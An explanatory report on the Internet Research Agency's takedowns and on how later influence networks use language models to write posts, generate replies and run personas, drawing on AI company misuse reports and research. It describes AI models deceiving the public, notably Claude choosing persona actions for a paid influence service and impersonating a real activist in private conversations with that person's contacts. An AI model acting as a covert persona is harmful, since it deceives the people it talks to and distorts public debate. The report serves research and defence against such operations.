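# The Internet Research Agency takedowns: what removing its accounts achieved, and which tactics still work against AI-generated networks

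## What the Internet Research Agency was and how its accounts worked

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St. Petersburg, Russia, whose employees ran social media accounts while posing as Americans. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government catering contracts and close ties to President Vladimir Putin, financed it. The company first targeted Russian and Ukrainian audiences, turned to the United States in 2013 and 2014, and became more active there after the 2016 presidential election. The platforms shut down most of its known accounts in 2017. The IRA is the best documented case of a fake-account network being taken down, because prosecutors described its staff and budget, and the platforms gave its posts to the US Senate, which had two research teams audit them. A language model can now write a fake persona's posts and reply to strangers as that persona, so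 the IRA record is worth rereading to learn which of the methods that worked against an office of paid writers still work against a network that needs hardly any.

An influence operation is an organized effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. Its fake accounts each present a persona, an invented person or group such as a Texan patriot, a Black activist or a local newspaper. Much of what personas post is true or is ordinary opinion, so platforms need a reason to remove accounts that does not depend on content. The usual reason is coordinated inauthentic behavior, which means that accounts work together while misleading people about who runs them. In a takedown, a platform removes a set of accounts that it judges to belong to one operation.

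### The workplace

Much of the public record on the company's structure comes from a 2018 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. Prosecutors alleged that a management group oversaw departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimization, information technology and finance, with an office at 55 Savushkina Street as a hub. They said that by April 2014 the company also had a department for the United States, at times called the "translator project", and that more than eighty employees worked in it by July 2016. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), found these allegations consistent with much of what former employees had told journalists. Press reports that the Committee drew on put the whole staff at about 400 in 2015, working twelve-hour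 shifts in nearly forty rooms. If the total was still about 400 in July 2016, roughly one employee in five worked in the U.S. department.

By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded 73 million rubles, or about $1.25 million. This covered all of what Prigozhin's companies called Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians and other countries, and the indictment gives no separate figure for the American work. To show how minor the IRA's Facebook advertisements were, the Committee compares the monthly budget with the roughly $100,000 the IRA spent on them over two years. That conclusion holds, but the comparison overstates what the American department cost.

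Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, described a quota for each shift of five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts, or one item every three to four minutes over twelve hours. Documents that hackers leaked in 2014 gave other targets. Each worker was expected to run six Facebook accounts, with at least three posts a day and 500 subscribers by the end of the first month, and ten Twitter accounts, with fifty tweets a day. Former staff told The Guardian that monthly pay ran from about 45,000 rubles (roughly $700) to 65,000 (roughly $1,000) for the English-language team, and that managers penalized people who missed their quota or copied earlier posts.

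"Specialists" in the American department worked day and night shifts to match US time zones and kept lists of US holidays. According to one former employee, managers forbade them to promote Russia or Putin, since Americans do not normally talk about either. Reviewers checked whether posts looked American and gave guidance on the mix of text, graphics and video, how many accounts to run, and which account should lead and which should promote it. In September 2016 a reviewer criticized the specialist behind a Facebook group called "Secured Borders" for publishing too few attacks on Hillary Clinton.

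The company also sent employees to the United States. Two of them, Aleksandra Krylova and Anna Bogacheva, obtained visas under false pretenses and toured nine states in June 2014. Before the trip, they bought cameras, SIM cards and disposable phones and discussed "evacuation scenarios". A third employee spent four days in Atlanta that November. The trips' contribution is uncertain, and the Committee treats them as a small part of a wider, mostly online effort to study Americans. In June 2016, a Texas activist told specialists posing as Americans to focus on "purple states", and they then used the phrase in their own instructions.

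### The scale of the operation

*The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, 2018), one of the two audits for the Senate, has the fullest count. The table uses its figures, except for the Twitter dates, which come from the other audit.

| Platform | Accounts | Posts | Engagements | Dates covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 81 pages | 61,483 | 76.5 million | January 10, 2015 to August 28, 2017 |
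| Instagram | 133 | 116,205 | 187.3 million | January 7, 2015 to October 26, 2017 |
| Twitter | 3,841 | about 10.4 million (about 6 million original) | about 73 million, on original tweets only | 2009 to 2018 |
| YouTube | 17 channels | 1,107 videos | not available | September 2015 to July 2017 |

*The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018* (2018), by the other team, Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, used the same companies' submissions but counted 67,502 Facebook posts and 8.5 million tweets, so the totals are accurate to within about 10 percent at best. The January 2015 starting dates may only reflect the Committee's request for data from that month onward. Americans could read far fewer tweets than the total, because 57 percent were in Russian and only 36 percent, about three million, were in English.

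Accounts of the IRA often confuse reach, engagement and effect. Reach is the number of people who may have come across a post. Facebook estimated that IRA posts reached up to 126 million people on Facebook and 20 million on Instagram. Engagement is the number of likes, shares, comments and other reactions, so one enthusiastic follower can account for hundreds. The distinction is less clear for Twitter. The Committee reports that 1.4 million users engaged with IRA tweets, while Mueller (2019), in *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election*, gives about the same number for people whom Twitter notified because they may have been in contact with an IRA account. Effect is whether the operation changed what people believed or how they voted. DiResta and colleagues write that "we can't tell from this data" whether it swung the election.

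The reach and engagement figures are hard to reconcile. Facebook's numbers imply about 0.6 engagements for each person reached on Facebook and more than nine on Instagram. DiResta and colleagues suspect that the Instagram reach estimate is too low, since reposts there are hard to trace, but they also raise the possibility that the IRA bought engagement from click farms, businesses that sell fake likes. Some of the engagement that makes Instagram look like the IRA's most successful platform may therefore be fake.

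A minority of the accounts also drew nearly all the attention. Howard and colleagues found that the twenty most liked of the 81 Facebook pages drew 99 percent of all engagement, and that forty of the 133 Instagram accounts drew 99 percent of the likes. In the six months after the election, the volume of posts rose by 238 percent on Instagram, 59 percent on Facebook and 52 percent on Twitter.

### The life of a persona

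Researchers at Clemson University sorted the English-language Twitter accounts into five types. The largest group, 617 accounts, posed as right-wing Americans. About 230 posed as left-wing Americans, often Black activists. The rest imitated local news feeds, played hashtag games (word games that Twitter users join by adding a shared tag) or spread a hoax about poisoned Thanksgiving turkeys. The data give the clearest record of how the right-wing and left-wing accounts operated over time.

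The IRA often registered accounts long before using them. In *Twitterbots*, an analysis of the Twitter archive, the security company Symantec found an average of 177 days between an account's creation and its first tweet. Staff created many accounts in batches; in May 2014 alone they set up 514 that would later serve as amplifiers. Symantec read the delay as evidence of careful planning. Some of it probably was planned, but a minority of very old accounts could raise the average considerably, and *Engaging with others*, a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, found that many IRA accounts sat idle for years. DiResta and colleagues also found accounts that the IRA seems to have taken over from a commercial botnet, a stock of automated accounts for hire.

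Next the account needed something to post, and the quickest way to get it was to borrow it. An account could also change its persona, as @army_of_jesus_ did on Instagram. Judging by the posts that Facebook attributed to it, the account opened in January 2015 with jokes about Kermit the Frog, switched to The Simpsons that August, and turned to Christianity in January 2016, after 915 posts. The operators presumably wanted to keep their followers while trying a theme that might attract more. (Facebook may have attributed the Kermit posts wrongly, but other accounts in the data changed identity in the same way.) Once the religious theme became popular, the operators reused successful posts. One picture of Jesus drew 87,750 likes in March 2016 and 84,469 when they posted it again in June.

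On Twitter, new personas introduced themselves by replying to strangers. *Engaging with others* tracks when personas replied to or retweeted outsiders, meaning accounts that the IRA did not run. Over the first thousand tweets of a left- or right-wing persona, replies to outsiders fell from about 15 percent of its output to under 5 percent. The habit was strongest in the autumn of 2015. It returned among right-wing personas in the summer of 2016, after a new group of them had appeared earlier that year. This second wave is the best evidence that personas replied more when they were new, and that the habit was not just a temporary policy. The study describes the targets as prominent accounts in the communities that the personas wanted to join, though they had fewer followers than the accounts that ordinary political users were replying to.

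A period of growth followed, lasting until about August 2016. Roughly half of the accounts' output in this period was the personas' own tweets, and half was retweets of outsiders. Average follower counts rose throughout, but the median rose much less, especially among left-leaning accounts, so a few accounts gained most of the new followers.

The accounts turned to politics last, and how they did so differed by platform. On Facebook, staff slipped occasional political messages into a stream of harmless ones. The "Army of Jesus" page, which had over 216,000 followers by the time Facebook removed it, posted devotional messages through late October 2016, claimed on November 1 that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and returned to devotional messages the next day. Only 7 percent of Facebook posts, 18 percent of Instagram posts and 6 percent of tweets named Clinton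 or Donald Trump. The Senate Intelligence Committee attributes the low share to the need to build credible characters. That explains the prayers and cartoons, but much of the rest was divisive material about race, immigration and guns, which served the IRA's purposes without naming a candidate.

On Twitter, the right-wing personas switched mostly to retweeting outside accounts in mid-September 2016, and the left-wing personas did the same in early October. These retweets made up more than 90 percent of their output until about May 2017. They retweeted more than 100,000 outside accounts, mostly small, unverified ones that shared the persona's politics. *Engaging with others* suggests that the most likely purpose was to amplify real Americans whose opinions were useful to the agency. By the end, most of the text the personas circulated was genuine, so moderators had little to object to in any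 single post.

Few IRA accounts carried the operation's own messages. Symantec counted 123 main accounts, each with at least 10,000 followers, and 3,713 auxiliary accounts that mainly retweeted. Software ran most of the auxiliaries and nearly all the fake news outlets, with occasional manual intervention. DiResta and colleagues stress instead that skilled people ran the personas. Both descriptions can be right, because many accounts were automated but the influential ones were mostly manual. The most successful, @TEN_GOP, posed as Tennessee Republicans and appears to have been manual. It collected over six million retweets from fewer than 11,000 tweets. Only 1,850 of those retweets came from other IRA accounts, so the auxiliaries did little to spread its tweets by retweeting them. The IRA's software could repeat and schedule posts but could not hold the conversations through which personas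 got started.

### Where the network was vulnerable

Paid staff were the first weakness. Savchuk and other former employees talked to reporters, and someone leaked internal documents as early as 2014. Prosecutors also traced the money behind the salaries through about fourteen bank accounts in the names of Prigozhin's affiliated companies, which labeled the payments as software support. In September 2017 one specialist, Irina Kaverzina, wrote to a relative that "the FBI busted our activity (not a joke)". A language model can replace most of the writers, which reduces this kind of evidence, but some remains because somebody still has to run the network and pay for it.

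The IRA's audiences grew slowly, which made them hard to replace. @TEN_GOP took most of two years to gain almost 150,000 followers, and the IRA set up two backup accounts in case Twitter removed it. Twenty pages drew nearly all of the IRA's Facebook engagement, so a handful of removals could destroy most of what the operation had built there. A language model can fill an account with plausible posts in an afternoon. It is less clear whether it can also shorten the months spent finding followers, but it would help most with replies, which IRA staff wrote by hand.

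Staff under a quota also reused material. DiResta and colleagues found the same images on several pages under different logos, sometimes with identical text. Investigators can use these repeats to connect pages, but the IRA took many of its images from real Americans, so a match may only lead back to them. An AI model can word every post differently at almost no cost, which would leave investigators no repeated text to match.

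The plainest signs that the IRA ran these accounts were technical and did not depend on what the accounts wrote. The company connected through rented servers in the United States to hide its location, but a significant number of its Twitter accounts had registration addresses at its own building in St. Petersburg or at a single address in Venezuela. The account data of some supposed American news outlets included the name of a Russian mobile phone company. Two YouTube channels shared one Gmail address. John Kelly, whose company Graphika worked on the second audit, told the Committee that "literally the same computer" registered and operated personas on the left and on the right.

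## How influence networks use AI-generated personas and replies

IRA specialists spent most of their shifts writing, and a language model can now do nearly all of that work. The IRA also needed accounts to post from, internet connections that hid its location in St. Petersburg, and people to read the posts, none of which a language model can supply. In the operations that researchers and AI companies have described since 2023, a few operators, sometimes only one, produced what would once have taken an office of writers, but most of these operations found few readers.

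### What a model supplies and what it does not

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, because each company can read what users ask its models to do. Their case reports cover almost every job in the IRA's American department, including inventing personas' biographies, writing posts in bulk, translating them, replying to strangers and doing office work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers nine influence operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude, Anthropic's model, draft employment contracts and job descriptions, then help decide which staff to keep or fire. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that other Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses.

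AI may save influence networks the most labor in translation. The IRA had reviewers check whether posts looked American. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, describes a Russia-linked operation built around a fake research institute. Its operators promoted the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. Brandt writes that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign operations. Some operations still hire people. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for produced much of the research published by a Russian front organization in Latin America.

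The companies often catch an operation while its operators are still preparing it, so some cases in their record look small because they ended early. The record also leaves out anyone who uses an open-weight model, which people can download and run without the maker seeing how they use it.

Operators who use AI still have to register, buy or hijack their accounts. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build software for managing about a thousand fake X accounts. The software kept each account active for a while before putting it to work, but the company still had to obtain the accounts and the internet addresses they used. Operators in Iran, where Anthropic blocks access to Claude, needed foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, to reach it.

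Reaching an audience is harder. Investigators often rate operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far content spread beyond an operation's own accounts. Category One operations stay within a single community on one platform. Category Two operations post on several platforms, with little sign that real people picked up the content. Category Three operations also use several platforms, with some signs that real people picked it up. The table gives Anthropic's ratings for its nine cases.

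| Operation | What the operators ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run, Central African Republic | Stories for an FM radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, personas and posts, mostly for Iranian platforms | Three |
| United Arab Emirates, against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a front human-rights group | Three |
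| Bangladesh, for the Awami League party | Automated fake-news videos | Three |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Two |
| Istanbul technology company, aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | Impersonation on Telegram, Instagram networks and its own broadcasters | Two |
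| Kenya, for the government | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| Russian state media staff | Articles and captions for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | none given |

Anthropic applies the scale loosely. It rated the Bangladeshi operation a Three despite finding no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. The highest rating in the table is more reliable, because the radio station already had listeners. Across the nine cases, the widest genuine reach came when state media carried the material. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented news stories, gets its audience in a similar way, by placing the stories with social media influencers.

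### The forecast of malicious AI swarms

A more ambitious use would hand the running of the accounts to models as well as the writing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents, meaning models that can take actions such as posting as well as produce text. To count as a swarm, the set must do five things:

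1. keep persistent identities and a memory of what they have done;
2. coordinate toward shared goals while varying tone and content;
3. adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people say back;
4. run with minimal human oversight;
5. be able to work across several platforms.

The IRA managed some of this by hand. Its personas lasted for years and worked on several platforms, but each adjustment required a reviewer's note and a specialist's shift. Schroeder and colleagues argue that these costs and delays limited the IRA. In 2016, 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the IRA's content there. They expect AI swarms to run huge numbers of small experiments, spread the versions that work and settle into communities for long periods. They are most concerned about false consensus, in which people adjust their opinions to match what many apparently independent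 people around them think.

The article, published in the Policy Forum of the journal *Science*, is a forecast and a policy argument, and it includes no measurements of a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues describe their account of the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms recommend and moderate content and sell advertising. Evidence supports some of their argument, such as laboratory experiments in which models changed people's beliefs, but the claim that thousands of personas could steer a public debate is a projection. They also propose remedies, including continuous detection on platforms and an international observatory to share evidence.

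Whether the forecast comes true depends a good deal on what limited the IRA. If it couldn't produce enough text, a language model removes that limit. But the audits suggest its bigger problem was a lack of audience, since most of its Facebook pages drew almost no engagement. Schroeder and colleagues could reply that a swarm would test thousands of personas and find the popular ones sooner. That is plausible, but nobody has documented a covert operation doing it.

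Operators have used AI models in three ways. Some publish generated posts on accounts that build a following, some post generated replies under other people's posts, and a few let a model run personas largely on its own. Defenders need to respond differently to each type, because an operator loses an audience when a platform removes an account with followers, but may lose nothing when it removes an account that only comments.

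### Generated posts on accounts that build followers

AI-generated personas are the closest successor to the IRA's pages. The best evidence that they can attract an audience comes from accounts that may have no political sponsor. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 channels and accounts, mostly on YouTube, that presented AI-generated commentators or deepfakes (AI imitations of real people) as experts on world affairs. One invented commentator appeared on so many channels (154) that users turned the character into a meme. The channels gained views and subscribers, some of whom left comments and questions, even though most of the YouTube videos carried a label disclosing AI use.

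Most of these channels were created in 2026, and Sadek and Turner published in July, so generated personas can evidently find some audience within months. The IRA's @TEN_GOP built its following over most of two years, but the comparison is rough because the public summary gives no subscriber totals and some channels are much older. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that they worked together, but thought advertising money was a possible motive. Much of the commentary was factual, although anti-Western and pro-Chinese themes recurred. By the time they published, more than 200 of the YouTube channels were gone, some for breaking the platform's rules.

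Operations with a clearer political purpose have done worse. LKM Company's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, many of them real news stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant. The operators sometimes had Claude slant the same story in opposite directions for different readers. The articles carried the bylines of invented journalists, and each site had its own X account. Most of the content that Anthropic could trace drew little visible response, and the X accounts' early followers included fake personas. The fake institute that Brandt describes used generated personas, profile photos and videos of people talking to the camera. Most of its posts drew few views, and OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category Three.

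Some operators still plan their personas much as the IRA did. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group, probably at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, that posed as Americans complaining that data centers raised their electricity bills. The group used ChatGPT to write short comments, make or edit images, and polish internal reports. Those reports laid out plans to build trustworthy everyday personas on Facebook, starting with lifestyle and current-affairs posts, and to keep backup accounts. The IRA's "Army of Jesus" page had moved from harmless posts to politics in much the same way. OpenAI gives no follower counts for the group, so the reports are evidence of little beyond its intentions.

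Influence networks' use of AI-generated personas and replies is well documented, through both prompts and published posts. But there is no documented case of a covert political network using generated posts to build a large following of real people.

### Generated replies under other people's posts

IRA staff had to write replies by hand, and their personas posted few replies once established. An operation that uses a language model to write them can consist entirely of replies.

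*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency and apparently used ChatGPT. The researchers named it fox8 after one of the websites it advertised. They noticed it because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals, including the words "as an ai language model". On average, replies made up 36 percent of an account's posts, retweets and quotes 38 percent, and original tweets 26 percent. Many of the replies went to other fox8 accounts. Any two fox8 accounts were about twelve times as likely to be linked by a reply as two accounts from a comparison group that had also posted the phrase. The fox8 accounts averaged 74 followers, about 14 of them from inside the network. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, so they predated ChatGPT, and some used selfies stolen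 from real people.

A reply on demand is a comment that a model writes for one particular post, not just any generated comment posted as a reply. OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) gives an early example. Operators linked to Russia used ChatGPT to debug posting software for Telegram, then to answer specific posts as invented Americans on the left and right. Sometimes two of these personas argued opposite sides under the same post. One of the three channels they replied to most posed as a conservative American veteran, but Meta says it was run from Iran. At least a dozen accounts posted the comments, very few of which received a like or a reply, and the operation rated Category One.

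The operators in OpenAI's *Corrupt Comment* (2024) used a simpler method. They generated English comments attacking the Anti-Corruption Foundation of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and posted them under tweets by its members. OpenAI saw no sign that the model had been given those tweets, many of which were in Russian. Most of the accounts had no followers, and nobody replied to them. Generating a reply to each specific post removes two weaknesses of comments written in advance, which are likely to fit their threads badly and which investigators can find by looking for the same theme under unrelated posts.

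OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) gives the fullest account of a reply network. The network's operators prompted ChatGPT mainly in Chinese, on subjects that matched the Chinese government's interests. One operator claimed in a prompt to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, which OpenAI could not verify. The operators staged conversations in which a "main" account, often apparently created for a single post, published something and a series of other accounts replied. ChatGPT wrote both the posts and the replies. For a TikTok video about the closure of the U.S. Agency for International Development, it also produced the channel's name and the subtitles.

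The operation's name comes from its attack on *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of hostile comments about the game in Chinese, then a long article that used those comments as evidence of a widespread backlash. Their other main target was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticized Chinese investment in the province of Balochistan. A TikTok account and a Facebook page posted a video falsely accusing Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film, and the operators generated hundreds of short comments in English and Urdu to make it look as if many people were reacting.

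The networks put little effort into their personas. An account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. IRA reviewers would have objected to these mismatches, but a commenting account only has to add to the number of comments, and few readers check who posted them.

Two of the TikTok videos received about 25,000 likes between them, and the main account's tweets typically had around 10,000 views each. These are the highest figures in any of OpenAI's reply cases, but OpenAI suspected that the likes and views might be fake because ChatGPT had written many of the comments on the same posts. Even if every like was genuine, the two videos together received fewer than a third as many as the IRA's most popular picture of Jesus. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three if the engagement was real, and lower if it was not.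 The operation did poorly on Facebook, where two pages had no followers, and on Reddit, where one of three posts received 44 upvotes and the other two were blocked or taken down.

OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. Its staff gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then requested large numbers of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer, praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or mocking Vice President Sara Duterte. These comments were more tailored than stock comments but less so than replies written on demand, because they were based on themes drawn from the discussion and did not respond to a single post. The company also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches advertising the operation to its presumed client.

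On TikTok, dozens of accounts commented on videos from five channels that the company itself ran. The channels all posted the same videos with different captions. On Facebook, the operators commented on stories from mainstream news outlets, which already had readers. They posted at least thousands of comments in all. Most of those OpenAI found had no likes, shares or replies, and none had ten or more. OpenAI rated the operation Category Two. But likes are a poor measure of how many people read a comment under a popular news story, so the Facebook comments may have reached more people than the rating implies.

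Generated replies have the strongest evidence of the three types. OpenAI saw the requests for them and then found the same text posted publicly in several unrelated operations. The replies' reach is much less certain.

### Largely autonomous personas

In all of these reply networks, people chose the targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that delegated part of that choice to Claude. Its operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries and gave each account a persona with its own political outlook. Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. It wrote the comments in the appropriate language, and it also wrote prompts for image generators and judged the pictures they produced.

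The accounts approached tens of thousands of real ones. That figure does not measure how many people answered or were persuaded. Nothing the operation posted went viral, but the operator seems to have preferred steady contact and moderate opinions to attention. Anthropic calls such systems semi-autonomous. The operation fits part of the definition that Schroeder and colleagues use, because it had lasting personas, varied its content and ran on two platforms. The published account does not show that it learned from people's reactions, and a person still supplied the clients' political aims.

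In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, operators whom the company linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the activist's style. They then told Claude, in Persian, that it was that person and had it hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize that AI was involved. Memory files allowed the agent to keep producing material without someone directing each session, although a committee reviewed the operation's content. The operators did not need to build an audience because the activist already had contacts, and the conversations were private, so a search for networks in public posts would not find them.

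The pro-Awami League operation in Bangladesh ran with less supervision but was much more limited. One man's program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. The results were converted to video, and a second program scheduled them for YouTube about a month ahead. Because the videos were scheduled so far in advance, the operation could not respond to anyone or adapt in real time, as a swarm must.

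Testing suggests that fully autonomous influence campaigns were not yet possible in the spring of 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively on its own. The version with full safety training refused the tasks from the start. Newer models may do better. Largely autonomous personas are currently the least documented type. A handful of cases are known, nearly all from a single company's account, and none meets all five conditions for a swarm.

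### The November 2026 midterms

Around the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers mostly found influence networks using older methods, with AI used for video. On October 30, 2026, Graphika's *The #Americans* identified three sets of X accounts tied to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network. Some of the accounts posed as American voters. One set was a single account that had replaced one already removed from X. In another, four old Spamouflage accounts promoted a conservative persona with 14,700 followers. The third centered on an account about Philippine culture that had been dormant from 2022 to 2024 and had more than 200,000 followers. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked or bought the account, but either way it gave the operators an audience that most of their personas lacked.

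Graphika mentions AI in connection with one video. Posts in all three sets contained the wide punctuation marks that a Chinese-language keyboard produces, which suggests that people typed at least some of the English. Most of the engagement came from inside the networks. Linvill told the Associated Press that Spamouflage is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" (ABC News, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, 2026).

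The Russian operations relied on short-lived accounts and fabricated videos. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, from September 2026, attributes one set to the campaign Operation Overload and to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Prigozhin founded. X accounts that were probably fake or repurposed spread videos accusing Democratic candidates of corruption, and X later suspended the accounts. Some videos carried the logos of real news outlets. Others showed celebrities, including Julia Roberts, apparently promoting an anti-Democratic hashtag. Graphika found that these used authentic footage with text laid over it. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts, described similar celebrity videos as deepfakes, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).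 If both are right, the operators used AI for some videos and ordinary editing for others.

Bloomberg found that the view counts on such posts were inflated, according to Meduza. A clip could get 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. A Storm-1516 video making a baseless accusation against James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, passed 1.3 million views in October, but that count alone does not show how many people watched it. Two Democratic members of Congress said that a classified intelligence report describes Moscow using AI tools against candidates, but they did not publicly name the tools.

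None of these midterm reports describes replies generated on demand or personas that a model ran by itself. Operators may not have used these methods much, or researchers may have missed them. The keyboard marks that helped link the Spamouflage accounts came from people typing, so a network that posted English directly from a model would probably not have left them.

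## Finding the first accounts and mapping the rest of the network

To take down a network, investigators first need at least one seed account, meaning an account they know belongs to the network. They then look for accounts that post the same material, are active at the same hours or connect from the same computers. Twitter already had software for finding related accounts in 2016, and used it against accounts that told Clinton supporters they could vote by text message. But neither Twitter nor Facebook mapped the IRA's network until outsiders pressed them to look for Russian activity.

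### Where the first IRA accounts came from

Journalists were the first to expose the IRA. The Senate Intelligence Committee credits Andrei Soshnikov, a Russian reporter who went undercover as an IRA troll in 2013, and two long investigations that The Guardian and The New York Times Magazine published in 2015. The U.S. government gave the IRA little attention, and its main public assessment of Russian interference, in January 2017, mentioned the company only in passing.

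Others missed chances during the campaign. In October 2016 an FBI contractor analyzed 13 openly pro-Russian Twitter accounts with about 1.5 million followers between them, but apparently nobody passed the results to Twitter before the election. Facebook removed an IRA page called "Black Matters US" in 2016, and the IRA replaced it with one called "BM". Facebook could have used the first page as a seed account a year before it identified the network.

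Facebook's general counsel told senators in *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (2017) that the search that exposed the network began with advertising, after press reports and congressional leaders suggested that Russians had exploited the company's ad tools. Facebook had disabled about 5.8 million fake accounts in October 2016 alone, but its automated systems did not yet reflect what it later learned about fake accounts that focused on social or political issues. In September 2017, Stamos (2017), then Facebook's chief security officer, announced the first results: staff had traced about 3,000 ads, costing roughly $100,000, to about 470 connected accounts and pages.

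The same review included a much wider search for ads with any sign of a Russian connection, however weak. For example, it covered ads bought from a US internet address with the language set to Russian, a description that would fit many Russian speakers living in America. This search found about 2,200 more ads, worth about $50,000, that might have been political but did not necessarily break any rule. The IRA paid for almost all its ads in rubles, but any Russian business might do the same, and Stretch called currency alone a weak signal.

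Facebook estimated that the ads reached 11.4 million Americans, far fewer than the IRA's pages did. The ads helped investigators mainly because they promoted those pages, so investigators could follow each advertiser to the IRA's unpaid posts.

Facebook then shared its list with other companies. Twitter reported in September 2017 that 22 of the roughly 450 accounts on the list had counterparts on Twitter, and that it had found another 179 accounts linked to those 22. None of the 201 had registered as an advertiser on Twitter, so a search of Twitter's own ad records would have missed them all. Twitter had already suspended some of the 22, mostly for spam. The 201 accounts were only about 5 percent of the 3,841 that Twitter eventually attributed to the IRA.

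From 2018, the FBI supplied some of the leads. On November 4 of that year, two days before the midterm elections, it told Facebook about online activity that it believed had foreign links. Facebook quickly found and blocked a set of accounts, most of them on Instagram. *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* (Gleicher, 2018) explains that the tip was useful because law enforcement could draw on evidence from outside Facebook, while Facebook's staff could connect accounts through their behavior and technical traces on the platform.

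Another lead came on election day, when a website run by people claiming to be the IRA published a list of Instagram accounts that the company had supposedly created. Facebook had already blocked most of them and blocked the rest after its own investigation. But Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, warned that trolls have an incentive to exaggerate their reach, and declined to say definitively that the IRA was responsible.

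The clearest case for government tips is Peace Data, a website that posed as an independent news outlet in 2020. Facebook's investigation began with information from the FBI about the network's activity outside Facebook. The site published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic between February and August, and people connected with the IRA's past activity ran a few fake accounts to promote it. Facebook (2020) counted 13 accounts and two pages, but the company later revised the number of accounts to eight.

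Peace Data would have been hard to find by looking for suspicious patterns on Facebook, because it had too few accounts to produce much repetition. Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) report in *IRA Again* that the personas also appeared on Twitter and LinkedIn and had AI-generated profile pictures, the first they had seen on known IRA-linked accounts. Real freelancers, many of them novices who apparently did not know whom they were working for, wrote many of the articles. People had also written the IRA's earlier posts, so the artificial faces were the new element. Facebook's *September 2020 CIB Report* (2020) describes another small IRA-linked network, aimed mainly at Turkey and Europe, that the company also found through the FBI.

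### What remains of these sources

The U.S. government has since closed much of the system that produced such tips. In a February 5, 2025 memo, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which both Facebook and Twitter had named as a regular contact. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation that April. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a plan to fold the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence, into other offices.

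The FBI can still warn a platform about an operation, and intelligence agencies still collect information on foreign governments. But no FBI unit now has the specific job of turning that information into leads for social media companies. Without one, useful information may not get to the platforms, just as the 2016 analysis apparently never reached Twitter.

Independent researchers, once an important source of leads, have also lost staff and access to data. In July 2018, the security company FireEye alerted Facebook to an Iranian network. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which Stamos founded after leaving Facebook, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation into its work. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. Graphika and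 the Clemson researchers still found networks around the 2026 midterms.

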